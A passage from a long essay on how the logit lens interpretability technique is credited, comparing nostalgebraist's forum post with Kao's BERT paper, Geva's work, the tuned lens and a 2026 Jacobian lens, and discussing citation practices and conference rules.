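Belrose's group wrote that the logit lens "was introduced by nostalgebraist (2020)". They cited the 2021 notebook separately, for the logit lens's failure on GPT-Neo and for the extension that keeps the last layer. They also thanked nostalgebraist for "discussions leading to this paper", so nostalgebraist contributed to the tuned lens through conversation as well as through earlier written work.

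The word "introduced" is fair for the name and for the use of the lens on GPT-2, but not for the calculation itself, which Kao's group had used earlier. The tuned lens paper does not cite their work. Although it is mainly about models that, unlike BERT, normalise before each sub-block, Kao's results would still have been relevant as evidence that a model's output layer can decode states it was not trained on.

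The group also overlooked Kao's paper when discussing another experiment. They replaced each layer of Pythia-6.9B in turn with one that does nothing, and found that only the first layer was crucial. They knew of a similar result in image networks, but wrote that to their knowledge the experiment "had never been replicated before in transformers". Kao's first abstract had reported in January 2020 that removing most layers of BERT left its outputs unchanged. Even if the details differed, Kao had already done the same kind of experiment on a transformer.

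Belrose's group gave much more credit to Jastrzębski's work on image networks. They adopted its view of layers as steps of refinement, repeated its derivation, and tested its prediction on Pythia-6.9B. At every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed at least slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The alignment was weak, but far stronger than it would be for random vectors of that size.

The way Belrose's group treated Geva's work is harder to defend. They wrote that Dar's group, Geva's group, and Millidge and Black had "used" the logit lens to interpret weights. For Geva's group they cited a 2022 paper, which had credited Geva's own earlier work and not nostalgebraist. They also cited that earlier work, but for its account of feed-forward layers as memories, and did not mention that it had also decoded the residual stream at every layer.

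A reader of the tuned lens paper would therefore think that Geva had borrowed the technique from nostalgebraist. The paper also stretches the name "logit lens" to cover decoding weights, which makes the whole family of vocabulary projections seem to come from the post.

FAR AI, a research organisation to which Belrose and Lev McKinney belonged, dates the paper to 14 March 2023 and cites it as a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. One version refers to a dataset released that April, which shows that the group later revised the paper.

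### A similar method in the same month

Belrose's group acknowledged one competitor, *Jump to Conclusions*, which Alexander Yom Din, Taelin Karidi, Leshem Choshen and Mor Geva posted in March 2023, shortly after the tuned lens paper. Its subtitle, *Short-Cutting Transformers with Linear Transformations*, describes the shared idea of using a linear map to jump over layers instead of running them.

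Belrose's group called Din's paper simultaneous work with a "relatively similar" method, and left a comparison for later. They very probably added this in a revision, because Din's paper appeared after theirs.

Geva co-wrote the paper, so this was the second time in three years that her line of research and nostalgebraist's led to similar methods within months of each other. This time, one group told its readers about the other. By then the two communities were citing each other's work, and a preprint is easy to update when a similar paper appears. Nothing in the tuned lens paper suggests that either group took the idea from the other. Both had an obvious reason to try it, because the logit lens assumes that all layers share a space, and this was a known weakness.

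### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a different correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. Anthropic presented the work to a general audience in a 6 July post, *A global workspace in language models*.

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures what happens when someone makes a tiny change to a middle layer's state. Each number in that state has some effect on each number in the final state, both at the same token and at later ones. The table of these effects is a matrix called the Jacobian. The group averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, *J*, for each layer, and then computed

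softmax(LayerNorm(*J* *h*) *W_U*)

If *J* is the identity, this is the logit lens. Otherwise it has the same form as the tuned lens without the constant, but its matrix is the Jacobian instead of a learned one. Suppose a middle state contains a number that is high in texts where the answer is "cat", but that the later layers cancel out. A tuned lens can learn to use that number to predict "cat". In the Jacobian, the number has zero effect because changing it doesn't change the output.

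Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to identify Mars from a description and then recall its colour. The J-lens decoded "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens also decoded "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments in the first 58% of the layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through, with "Mars" appearing only further down its list. The causal tests of 2023 could not have detected this failure.

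They then built six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The table shows the overall pattern.

| Lens | Vector it decodes | Source of the correction | Matching the model's next-token output | Finding intermediate concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | *h* | None | Second in most layers | Second |
| Tuned lens | *A* *h* + *b* | Training on the final output | Best | Worst |
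| Jacobian lens | *J* *h* | Average measured effects | Worst in most layers | Best |

The J-lens performed best on all six sets, though only modestly better than the logit lens on two of them. Its directions also influenced the model more. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses.

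Gurnee's group considered the plain logit lens "very useful" in practice and said the tuned lens had added nothing to what the other two lenses provide. But they chose prompts where the intermediate concept differs from the answer, which puts a lens trained to find the answer at a disadvantage. The tuned lens is still a good choice for studying how early a model's final answer becomes available.

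They also found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant. A constant can raise the probability of common words everywhere, which lowers perplexity and bias without revealing anything about the particular text. If the same is true of the models that Belrose's group studied, some of the improvement that group reported in early layers came from this effect.

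Gurnee and colleagues credited the logit lens for the idea of decoding middle layers with the unembedding matrix, and the tuned lens for the idea of a separate linear correction for each layer. They took the averaging from Hernandez and colleagues, who had used mean Jacobians to model single relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. They also adopted Dar's approach to decoding weights. They call the J-lens a "principled refinement of the logit lens", which makes the tuned lens a contributor to it but not a necessary step in its development.

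The word "principled" is open to question, because an average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian for any particular text. For example, if a change raises the score for "cat" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it affects the score in every context. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) found large differences between the average Jacobian and those for particular texts in four open models.

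They worked out that a direction's strength in *J* after averaging is the product of three quantities: the average size of its effect on the final layer, how steady that effect is across later tokens, and how similar it is across contexts. The J-lens therefore favours lasting, general content, such as a document's topic, over content that changes from word to word. This fits its success with intermediate concepts and its poor record at predicting the next token.

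### The attempt to replicate it on GPT-2

A LessWrong post then reported that the J-lens fails on GPT-2. Its author tested the 124-million and 355-million-parameter versions on 60 prompts, recording how highly each lens ranked the token the model ultimately favoured. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one, with a difference of one rank at the remaining layer. In the smaller model's early layers, the J-lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens never ranked it much below fortieth.

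The J-lens's poor result mostly agrees with the original paper, in which Gurnee and colleagues also found it to be the worst of the three at predicting the next token. It does badly on such a test because it is designed to display words like "Mars" while the model is preparing to write "red".

The author's other main test was fairer. It compared how well the lenses predicted tokens one to five places ahead, where the J-lens might have had an advantage because it accounts for effects on later positions. The J-lens predicted worse at every distance, and in the larger model the gap was wider for the later tokens than for the first. However, this test measured whether a lens can predict the text. The author did not test the main claim, that a lens can find a concept the text leaves out.

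Faulty code probably doesn't explain the results. The author confirmed that the J-lens becomes the logit lens when *J* is the identity, and checked the computed effects against actual small changes to the network. The first version of *J* came from 30 text sequences, but using 150 made almost no difference. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, as few as ten sequences had been enough for the J-lens to beat the other lenses at finding intermediate concepts.

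The author also found that a lens can score well on any test based on ranks by always predicting common tokens, as a tuned lens can do with its constant. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in *J* made the J-lens win at seven of the 11 layers, but across all 60 prompts it then produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas.

The choice of model may matter more than any of this. GPT-2's middle layers are unusually easy to read without a correction. The post cites a line from the tuned lens paper as support, about results that "did not generalize to other models", but that line concerns an experiment on reducing toxic language, not the quality of the predictions. Gurnee's group had studied only large commercial models in detail and listed as an open question whether smaller models have the same kind of intermediate concepts for a lens to find.

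## How do papers of 2025 and 2026 credit the technique?

Recent papers usually credit the logit lens to nostalgebraist's post alone. Of 13 works that explain the technique, 12 cite the post and one cites Geva's group instead. Eleven of the 13 are from 2025 or 2026. None of the 13 mentions Kao's BERT paper in its explanation of the lens.

Several of these works, however, give a formula that differs from nostalgebraist's, and one cites the post for nearly the opposite of what nostalgebraist found.

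### Thirteen works and their sources

Many researchers now use the lens to study questions far from those in the post. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, decoded the layers of multilingual models to see which languages appear while the models translate. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) examines how models choose between writing systems and looks in their late layers for words spelled in the Latin alphabet. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tracks where a model counting characters loses the right answer. *LLM Microscope* (2025) covers both the logit lens and the tuned lens in a study of what a model's internals reveal about whether its answer is correct.

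Two papers apply the lens to models that run the same layers several times. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) decodes the state at the end of each pass. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decodes the states of a model called Huginn. It is the only one of the 13 works that credits Geva's group instead of the post, and it cites two of Geva's papers for the finding that decoded tokens are often readable. It also tries a "coda lens", which runs the state through the model's last two transformer blocks before decoding it. nostalgebraist had tried something similar in the 2021 notebook by keeping a model's last layer as part of the decoding step.

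Three works study how predictions develop with depth, as the post did: Kongmanee's *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues' *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026), and Oskin's *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026). Of the other four, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* applies the lens to multiple-choice questions, and the rest are general accounts: Rai, Zhou and colleagues' *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

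About half of the 13 works came from one arXiv search whose query included the name nostalgebraist, and the rest were picked by hand. The search favours papers that credit the post, so the totals can't be generalised to the whole field. The table covers only what each work credits in its passages on the lens and related methods, and a work may cite other sources elsewhere.

| Work | Sources credited | Author's name | Compared with the post |
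|---|---|---|---|
| *Answer, Assemble, Ace* | The post, Geva, Dar and others together; early-exit work for the same operation | nostalgebraist | Matches |
| Rai and colleagues | The post; Geva and Dar for decoding weights | nostalgebraist | Matches, but claims priority for it |
| Kongmanee | The post | nostalgebraist | Matches |
| *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* | Geva | Not given | Does not cite it |
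| Trinley and colleagues | The post | Nostalgebraist | Wrong about normalisation |
| *LLM Microscope* | The post; Belrose for the tuned lens | nostalgebraist | Formula has no normalisation |
| *Locate, Steer, and Improve* | The post; Geva for decoding weights | nostalgebraist | Formula has no normalisation |
| *The Latin Substrate* | The post | Nostalgebraist | No normalisation mentioned |
| *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* | The post | nostalgebraist | Different normalisation |
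| *Beyond the Training Horizon* | The post | nostalgebraist | Matches |
| Gupta and colleagues | The post; Geva for a related test; early-exit work separately | Nostalgebraist | Understates its measurements |
| Oskin | The post and the tuned lens; Geva for value vectors; early-exit work separately | nostalgebraist | Nearly reverses its finding |
| *Agentic Large Language Models* | The post | Not given | Matches |

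"Matches" means that the work describes decoding with the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix. None of these formulas is exactly what nostalgebraist plotted in 2020, because the plots left out the normalisation's learned gain and offset.

Three of the works capitalise the pseudonym, which makes it look like a surname but does no harm. *Agentic Large Language Models* has a footnote saying that the lens was first introduced in "the following blog post", with a web address but no author. The teaching chapter from the Bau Lab mistakenly calls the post anonymous, though a pseudonym is a name that readers can search for and cite.

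### The Aya-23 study and normalisation

Trinley and Nakai's group wanted to know whether Aya-23-8B, Cohere's model for 23 languages, relies on English internally when it translates. They had the model translate single words, decoded every layer, and added up the probabilities of the right word and its synonyms in each of 13 languages. When Llama 3.1-8B translated from English to Chinese, English dominated until nearly the last layer. In layers 20 to 27, Aya-23 also gave some probability to other languages, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target, but English still had the highest probability.

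Trinley and colleagues wrote that they followed nostalgebraist in using the residual stream "before layer normalization". But in a note for transformer experts, nostalgebraist described taking the activations after normalisation and before the learned gain and offset. Perhaps someone misread what "before" referred to in that note. The group justified their choice by saying that it aligns better with the model's final outputs, but this seems backwards, because the model normalises its last state before producing an output.

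Leaving out the normalisation mainly changes how confident a layer looks. This matters here because Trinley's group applied a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. If that threshold applies to probabilities, doubling the middle state in the three-word example would lower the probability of "cat" from 0.19 to 0.09, so "cat" would no longer be counted, even though the state would still point in the same direction.

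Hidden states can also grow from layer to layer. In 12-layer models, Oskin found that they grew by a factor of 1.74 over the layers in which the answer emerges. Without normalisation, predictions from later layers would therefore tend to look more confident simply because the states are larger. A difference in size between Aya's states and Llama's could distort the comparison in the same way. The Aya-23 results could still be correct. The group's code may have normalised the states even though their formula doesn't, as happened with the *LM-Debugger* tool from Geva's group.

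*LLM Microscope* and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* also leave normalisation out of their formulas. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* explains that it omits normalisation from its equations for a transformer's layers to keep them simple. *LLM Microscope* also leaves it out of the tuned lens, although Belrose's group passed the translated state through the complete logit lens, including LayerNorm.

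*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* varies the technique in a less obvious way. It reads the residual stream just before each attention and feed-forward sub-block and applies the "corresponding" normalisation, which appears to mean that sub-block's own instead of the final one. Each normalisation has its own learned gain. Suppose one sub-block's gain triples the first number in the toy case and leaves the second unchanged. The state (0.5, 1) becomes (1.5, 1), which scores 3 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", so the top guess changes from "dog" to "cat". The paper studies where the right answer disappears, and some of the apparent changes between layers could come from the gains.

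### Was it the first technique of its kind?

Rai and colleagues called the logit lens "the first technique" to project a language model's intermediate activations into the vocabulary with the unembedding matrix. This is a stronger claim than that of nostalgebraist, who claimed only not to have seen the observation made elsewhere.

Kao's group had probably decoded BERT's hidden layers with the model's own output layer by January 2020, which makes their work a counterexample to the claim. That output layer includes an extra transformation, but the difference is too small to disqualify the counterexample.

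A better defence of the claim is that the review defines a language model as a transformer that predicts the next token, which excludes BERT. But in 2019 Elbayad's group had already trained a model's middle layers to predict the next word. The claim may well be true if it is limited to models that predict the next token and whose middle layers were not trained for early output. Rai's group wrote the review for newcomers to the field, who would not learn about either restriction from this sentence.

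The same review discusses complaints that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's calculations, often rediscover existing techniques. Rai's group urged the field to draw more on related outside research. Kao's paper would have been a good example, but the group's section on vocabulary projection doesn't mention it.

The review also gets the date of Geva's work wrong. It credits Geva's 2022 paper with showing that the lens can interpret a model's weights, and presents this as an advance made after the post. Geva's group had already decoded value vectors in December 2020, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* correctly credits that earlier paper. The review's order of events makes Geva's work look like an extension of nostalgebraist's, as the tuned lens paper had done.

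Kongmanee and *Agentic Large Language Models* say only that nostalgebraist's post "first introduced" the lens. That wording is easier to defend because it can mean that the post introduced the name "logit lens."

### What the post found

The most serious mismatch concerns the post's main result. Oskin writes that most of a network "looks empty" through the logit lens, which can interpret the last few layers but little before them. Oskin cites the post for this claim, and a table in the paper credits the post and other works with establishing that a model's intermediate content lies away from the directions its unembedding matrix reads.

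nostalgebraist reported nearly the reverse: GPT-2's middle layers make sense when decoded, and after the first layer "we're in output space the whole way".

Oskin may still be right about transformers. In the 12-layer models Oskin trained, the final prediction permanently took first place at layer 9.2 on average, and only at the last layer for 39% of positions. Geva's group had found something similar in GPT-2. But the tuned lens paper, which Oskin also cites, or nostalgebraist's 2021 notebook would have supported the claim much better than the 2020 post. Oskin's account of the post also makes it hard to see why anyone adopted the method.

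Gupta and colleagues made a smaller error. They wrote that the post "briefly mentioned" the idea that a model refines its guesses and "provided no quantitative evidence" for it. Refinement is a central theme of the post, and nostalgebraist measured it with ranks and KL divergence, though without averaging over many texts.

Gupta's group did provide averages, using the tuned lens on the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. When the first layer's top guess was one of those ten tokens, the final prediction was different in almost 80% of cases. One of the four models they tested was the largest GPT-2, which nostalgebraist had also used. Their study is an advance on the post, but they could have said so without denying that the post measured anything.

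Other papers are more careful than the post about what a reading means. *Beyond the Training Horizon* warns that a high score for a value shows that the hidden state lines up with the model's output space, but not that later computation uses the value, so its experiments also alter the hidden states to see what changes. *The Latin Substrate* limits its analysis to the last ten layers because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for people outside the field, points out that a model may depend on information that never reaches the top of the list, as nostalgebraist's "plasma" example had shown in 2020.

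### One source or several

Kongmanee is the clearest example of crediting a single source. The study gave GPT-2 a question with several documents, one containing the answer, and varied that document's position. At each position, Kongmanee used the lens to find the layer where the right answer first became the top guess and the layer where it became final. On average, the gap between these layers was largest when the document was in the middle of the input.

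Kongmanee's reference list has 11 posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, including nostalgebraist's, but nothing by Geva, Kao or Belrose and no early-exit research. The omissions matter beyond fairness because some of the missing work overlaps with Kongmanee's. Geva's 2022 paper had already recorded the layer at which GPT-2's final prediction moves into first place and stays there, which is close to Kongmanee's second measurement, but the study doesn't compare the two. Kongmanee also warned that a few dominant tokens can distort lens readings. Belrose's group had measured a similar bias two years earlier and proposed a correction for it.

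*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, by contrast, lists the post with papers by Geva, Dar, Katz and others as works that proposed decoding hidden states. It says the technique is called both "vocabulary projection" and "logit lens", and calls the operation equivalent to early exit, citing work by Dehghani's and Elbayad's groups, among others.

This list gives readers many more places to look, but it groups works from 2020 to 2024 as if they had all proposed the same thing, so it doesn't show who did what first. It still leaves out Kao's group, and some of the listed papers are mainly about weights.

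The claim of equivalence holds for the hidden state after a complete layer, but not for every vector the technique can decode. The output of a feed-forward sub-block, for example, is only part of a hidden state, so the model could never stop there. Early-exit systems also have a practical problem that the lens avoids. If one token skips the upper layers, later tokens have nothing to attend to at that position in those layers, so engineers have to supply a substitute.

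### Separate literatures for the same calculation

Oskin and Gupta's group each cite interpretability and early-exit research in separate paragraphs. Gupta and colleagues discuss the logit lens and the tuned lens in a paragraph on decoding layers, and cite Elbayad's paper in another on models that vary their depth to save computation. They do not point out that both lines of work use much the same calculation.

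In what they called early-exiting experiments, Gupta's group counted how often the tuned lens's top guess at a layer matched the model's final prediction. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely for punctuation and function words such as "the" as for other words. This saves no computation, because the full model has to run to supply the final prediction. For this kind of experiment, they cited Din's paper and two of Geva's. In one of those two, from December 2020, Geva's group had made the same count with the plain lens. So Gupta's group credited nostalgebraist for reading a middle layer and Geva for checking whether that reading matches the final prediction.

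Later papers also classify Din's paper differently. Rai's group and Gupta's group discussed it alongside the tuned lens. Oskin grouped a paper on shortcuts through learned linear maps, almost certainly Din's, with systems that train middle layers for early exit. The first grouping is more accurate because Din's method fits separate maps to an existing model, although one of its purposes was to save computation.

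Oskin has some evidence for keeping the two literatures apart. Oskin trained models to align every layer with the output, as early-exit training does. They did as well as ordinary models on three standard measures of language ability, but the number of directions their hidden states effectively used in the earlier layers fell from about 25 to 14. Early-exit training may therefore change the middle layers that interpretability researchers want to examine, so results from such models may not apply to ordinary ones. The models were small and of a single design, and larger ones may behave differently. The finding is a reason to distinguish the two kinds of model when citing results, although the decoding step is the same in both.

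### Counting the citations

A citation count for the post would be hard to interpret. Scholarly indexes match references by details such as author, title and DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register for papers. Forum posts don't normally have a DOI. An index could create separate records for "nostalgebraist" and "Nostalgebraist", and would probably miss a footnote that contains only a web address.

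Some papers also use the technique without citing anyone at the point of use. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) and *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) each have an appendix on the logit lens that names no source. This is normal if the main text has already given one, but searching for the term will give a different total from searching for the reference.

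The second of these papers also uses nearly the same layout as nostalgebraist's first plots. Its grids show the top decoded token at each layer and time step, coloured by the probability of the text token the model eventually produces. The model listens to speech, and the lens shows it anticipating the user's words. After the user says "pros", a middle layer decodes to "and", and after "and" it decodes to "con" and "cons". *PatchLens* calls such a grid the conventional way to present the lens. The convention may well come from the post, though a grid is also an obvious way to show layers against words.

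Links between forum posts are easier to count. A mirror copy of *interpreting GPT* lists more than 60 posts and comments that link to it. At least 18 are from 2025 or 2026, some as recent as July 2026. The list includes three versions of one reading list. It shows that people on forums still refer to the post, but it covers only forums, so it can't be used to estimate how often academic papers cite the post.

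## Why did a forum post become a standard citation?

The most likely explanation is that nostalgebraist named the method in a post about little else, on a forum whose readers were about to move into academic research on language models. The post had all these advantages at once, so we can't tell from the record how much each one mattered. We can rule out some simpler explanations, because Kao's paper on BERT was on arXiv under real names and its method also needed no training, yet authors who explain the logit lens seldom mention it.

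### What the post had that the papers lacked

Geva's 2020 paper makes a useful second comparison, because it contains the same calculation and appeared only four months after the post.

| Possible reason for the citations | The post | Kao's BERT paper | Geva's 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method needs no training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model predicts the next token | Yes | No | Yes |
| The authors named the operation | Yes | No | No |
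| The operation is the main subject | Yes | Only after revision | No |
| The work appeared on an AI safety forum | Yes | No | No |

The post and the two papers all use methods that need no training, so this can't explain why people cite the post instead of the papers. It may well explain why the technique itself is popular. In *Lenses*, the Bau Lab's teaching chapter, Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) say the method is special because it uses the model's own prediction head.

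The rise of GPT-style models probably hurt Kao's paper. Goswami and Bompilwar open their chapter with the launch of GPT-3, which they call a turning point. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research on language models, describes researchers moving into the field as models like GPT-3 appeared. Many of these newcomers would have had little reason to read a paper about BERT. But the type of model can't explain why the post did better than Geva's paper, because Geva's group also studied a model that predicts the next word. Later authors mostly credit Geva's group for decoding weights.

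The name is a more likely reason. Other researchers have reused the word "lens", as in the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. Goswami and Bompilwar also describe the Diffusion Lens, which Toker and colleagues (2024) used to produce a picture from each layer of an image generator's text encoder. A name also gives authors a reason to cite, because "logit lens" is a term with a known source. Without the name, they may regard multiplying a hidden state by the unembedding matrix as ordinary arithmetic, as Geva's group apparently did in 2020. Still, Alammar cited the post in 2021 without using the name, so the first academic citation didn't depend on the name.

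The post's focus on a single topic also helped. Decoding hidden states took up one section of Geva's paper, and Kao's first abstract didn't mention it. An author who needs a source for the logit lens can cite the post without explaining which part is relevant.

The public notebook may have helped the post get noticed, but it can't account for most of the citations of 2025 and 2026. It let readers check nostalgebraist's claims and try their own examples from the start. When a commenter wondered how GPT handles an instruction to end a sentence with a particular word, nostalgebraist suggested running the prompt in the notebook. Gurkenglas's comparison with the input required changing only one setting. This must have helped early readers, but the code did not stay reliable. A later commenter on *interpreting GPT* reported that changes to Hugging Face's software had affected it. By then people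 had other ways to run the lens, including Alammar's library. Goswami and Bompilwar link to a different notebook.

### Two research communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two groups that came to study language models separately. The first, in academic natural language processing, had its own workshop, BlackBoxNLP, from 2018 and its own track at the main ACL conference from 2020. The second called its work mechanistic interpretability, a term Chris Olah coined in 2020 for research on image models. He wanted to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. His colleagues turned to language models in 2021, and many people joined them out of concern about the risks of AI.

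This second group had little contact with the first. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, its members shared most of their research on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups, or at invite-only workshops. Many academics didn't know the community existed, and its members may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

nostalgebraist's post was therefore already in the place where the newer community looked for research. In the list of forum links on a mirror copy of the post, one dates from 2020, five from 2021, 12 from 2022 and 20 from 2023. Several come from material for newcomers, such as a reading list of favourite papers and a collection of open problems.

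The 2021 article by Elhage's group, which has a subsection on the logit lens, probably mattered more than any of these links. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who started there would soon find the 2020 post through Elhage's article, but nothing would lead them to a BERT paper from January 2020.

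The acknowledgments in early papers support this explanation by showing contact between the forum and the first authors to cite the post. But interest in language models was growing everywhere in these years, so the forum links would probably have increased anyway. People who shared the post also spread its name, so this evidence can't separate the effect of the name from that of the network.

The split between the communities doesn't explain why academics overlooked Kao's paper, because BERT was a central subject of academic interpretability at the time and Kao's group had posted the paper where academics look for research.

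Saphra and Wiegreffe quote academics who accused the newer community of neglecting their work and reinventing or rediscovering existing tools. One was Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, who wrote in 2023 that a paper had failed to engage with about five years of relevant research. But for the logit lens, academics have credited the forum post and forgotten Kao's academic paper. Belinkov co-wrote a paper that same year that described the lens as nostalgebraist's observation. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the post for the lens, along with a 2022 paper from Geva's group and a 2024 paper by Chuang and colleagues, but they don't cite Kao.

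### Obstacles to citing the post

No referee checked the post before it appeared, which some forum users regard as an advantage. Commenters on another LessWrong post, *publish or perish*, argued that waiting for peer review slows the exchange of ideas, and that experts discuss journal articles in private while anyone can read the comments on a blog. nostalgebraist's post partly supports their argument, because readers' questions led to new plots and a weaker claim in the post.

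A commenter can't insist on a correction, though, and the comment asking people to cite Kao's paper appears to have drawn no reply. A journal editor could have made the author respond, but peer review would not necessarily have gotten Kao credited. Refereed papers by Alammar and Geva's group also decoded hidden states without crediting Kao.

The pseudonym may put some authors off, but it should not affect how anyone judges the quality of the work. Reviewers at the main conferences already assess papers without knowing who wrote them. The pseudonym would matter more if nostalgebraist wanted to submit a paper. ACL Rolling Review, the shared system that handles submissions to ACL conferences, requires every author to have a profile with an accurate history of affiliations. This is difficult to provide without giving up a pseudonym.

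Changes to the text are another problem, because a citation to the 2020 post may refer to material from 2021. nostalgebraist labelled both major additions near the top but dated only one. Citing authors can reduce the confusion by giving the date they read a page, as Saphra and Wiegreffe did for the social media posts in their references. arXiv handles revisions better because it keeps every version, although the dates can still mislead, as with Kao's paper.

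Scholarly search tools also cover forum posts poorly. One LessWrong user, who used to prepare summaries of evidence for companies and governments, recalled almost always leaving out anything that Google Scholar and similar services did not index. The logit lens post has largely escaped this problem because readers can find it in the references of other papers, such as Elhage's article and the tuned lens paper.

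### What conferences require

The Association for Computational Linguistics has the most detailed rules. Its *Policies for Review and Citation* tells authors to cite all relevant earlier work, "regardless of when and how that work was presented to the community". They must also credit any work that influenced them. These rules are broad enough to include a forum post, though they don't mention blogs or forums.

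Authors may be excused for not knowing about unpublished work, especially if it is recent or rarely cited. They also don't have to make detailed comparisons with work that appeared less than three months before the submission deadline, but they should still cite and discuss it as far as they can.

Reviewers apply these rules fairly gently. In its reviewer guidelines, ACL asks them to point out missing research, refereed or not, but generally not to penalise authors for missing a preprint. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to treat a missing reference as a problem if the work was published at least three months before the deadline, and says that published is "not the same as 'put on arXiv'". It tells them to list other missing references as suggestions, which is presumably how they would treat a forum post.

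Under these rules, a group submitting in 2021 could reasonably have said that it didn't know of nostalgebraist's post. That excuse is weak now that so many papers cite the post. It is still a good excuse for missing Kao's preprint, because so few people mention the preprint in connection with the lens. The allowance is fair to authors, who can't read everything, but it also means that the more common an omission becomes, the less likely reviewers are to correct it. Someone who learned the technique from the post has to credit it in any case.

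The relevant passages from the other two major conferences are less specific. For its 2027 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) advises authors to cite "all related work", in answer to a question about whether they should cite their own earlier arXiv papers. It doesn't specify whether this includes blog posts. ICLR also accepts submissions that have already appeared on websites without peer review, so posting research on a forum first should not disqualify it. ICLR asks reviewers whether a paper's approach is "well-placed in the literature" and leaves each of them to decide what counts as literature.

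Under the NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026), authors can cite their own papers that are still under review if they attach an anonymous copy, so the conference accepts references to unpublished work. According to *NeurIPS Related Work*, an unofficial writing guide, the conference treats work that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous but still expects authors to cite it.

ACL also used to restrict preprints. For deadlines before 12 January 2024, authors could not post their paper under their own names, on arXiv or anywhere else online, from one month before the deadline until they received a decision. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this discouraged mechanistic interpretability researchers, who were used to sharing results immediately, from submitting to specialist language-processing venues.

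### Should forum authors post to arXiv?

In 2022, LessWrong users debated whether to put forum posts on arXiv. Supporters argued that an arXiv version is easier to find through Google Scholar, collects citations in one place, and gives the author a clearer claim to the result. Academics may also be more comfortable citing it. David Manheim had pushed for a forum post on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target, to be expanded into a paper. As evidence, he reported that the paper gained seven citations in its first year and 50 more after that.

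Opponents doubted that a second copy would add much besides status, since people searching for AI safety topics already find the forum posts, and web pages are easier to read and search than PDFs. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some members of the alignment community feared that wider publication would speed up dangerous AI capabilities, while others wanted more engagement with academics.

Turning a post into a paper can also take a lot of work. One author spent perhaps 20 hours writing a post and another 89 turning it into a paper, though much of that extra time went on useful additions. arXiv may still reject the result. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, submitted a simple PDF of a LessWrong post on how a small network learns. The moderators rejected it as a blog post, and later rejected a version in standard academic formatting. Dan Hendrycks supported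 putting the forum's best research on arXiv, but suggested that anything that took less than 300 hours should usually stay off it.

nostalgebraist's post, an informal account of one observation, might have failed that test. Turning it into a paper could have improved it, since a related-work section would have given nostalgebraist a reason to look for research like Kao's. But a place on arXiv might not have brought the post many more readers, since it did little for Kao's paper.
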